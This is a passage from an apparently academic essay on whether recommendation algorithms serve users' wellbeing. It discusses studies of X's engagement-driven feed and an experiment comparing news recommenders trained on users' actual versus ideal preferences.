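Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

The researchers then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. A feed that follows stated preferences may therefore satisfy people while confirming their prejudices.

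This study measured stated preferences and the emotions people reported after each tweet, which are at most indirect evidence of wellbeing. The stated preferences were also not independent of the algorithm. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so over time it shapes the chronological feed too. A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests how a feed can diverge from its users' values. Democrats reply to posts they disagree with, and the algorithm treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts. The audit's data fit this explanation, but the audit did not test whether it is the cause.

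An earlier experiment came closer to testing the endorsement condition. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read particular news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained a separate algorithm to predict each kind of preference, then tested both, along with random recommendations, on 6,488 new people. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms would have picked different articles. The algorithm for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the one for actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

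| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Theorists of wellbeing will interpret these results differently. Heathwood, who counts only desires for things that genuinely attract a person, could cite the first two rows, and defenders of endorsement could cite the other three. Khambatta and colleagues measured whether people felt better off after a single article, although their title claims that users were better off. They did not test whether readers of the finance tips later managed money better, or whether months of such recommendations would change what people ideally wanted.

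People's ideals can also be mistaken. If Owen used the ideal algorithm, it might send him sermons against dancing, and he might well report feeling better off for reading them.
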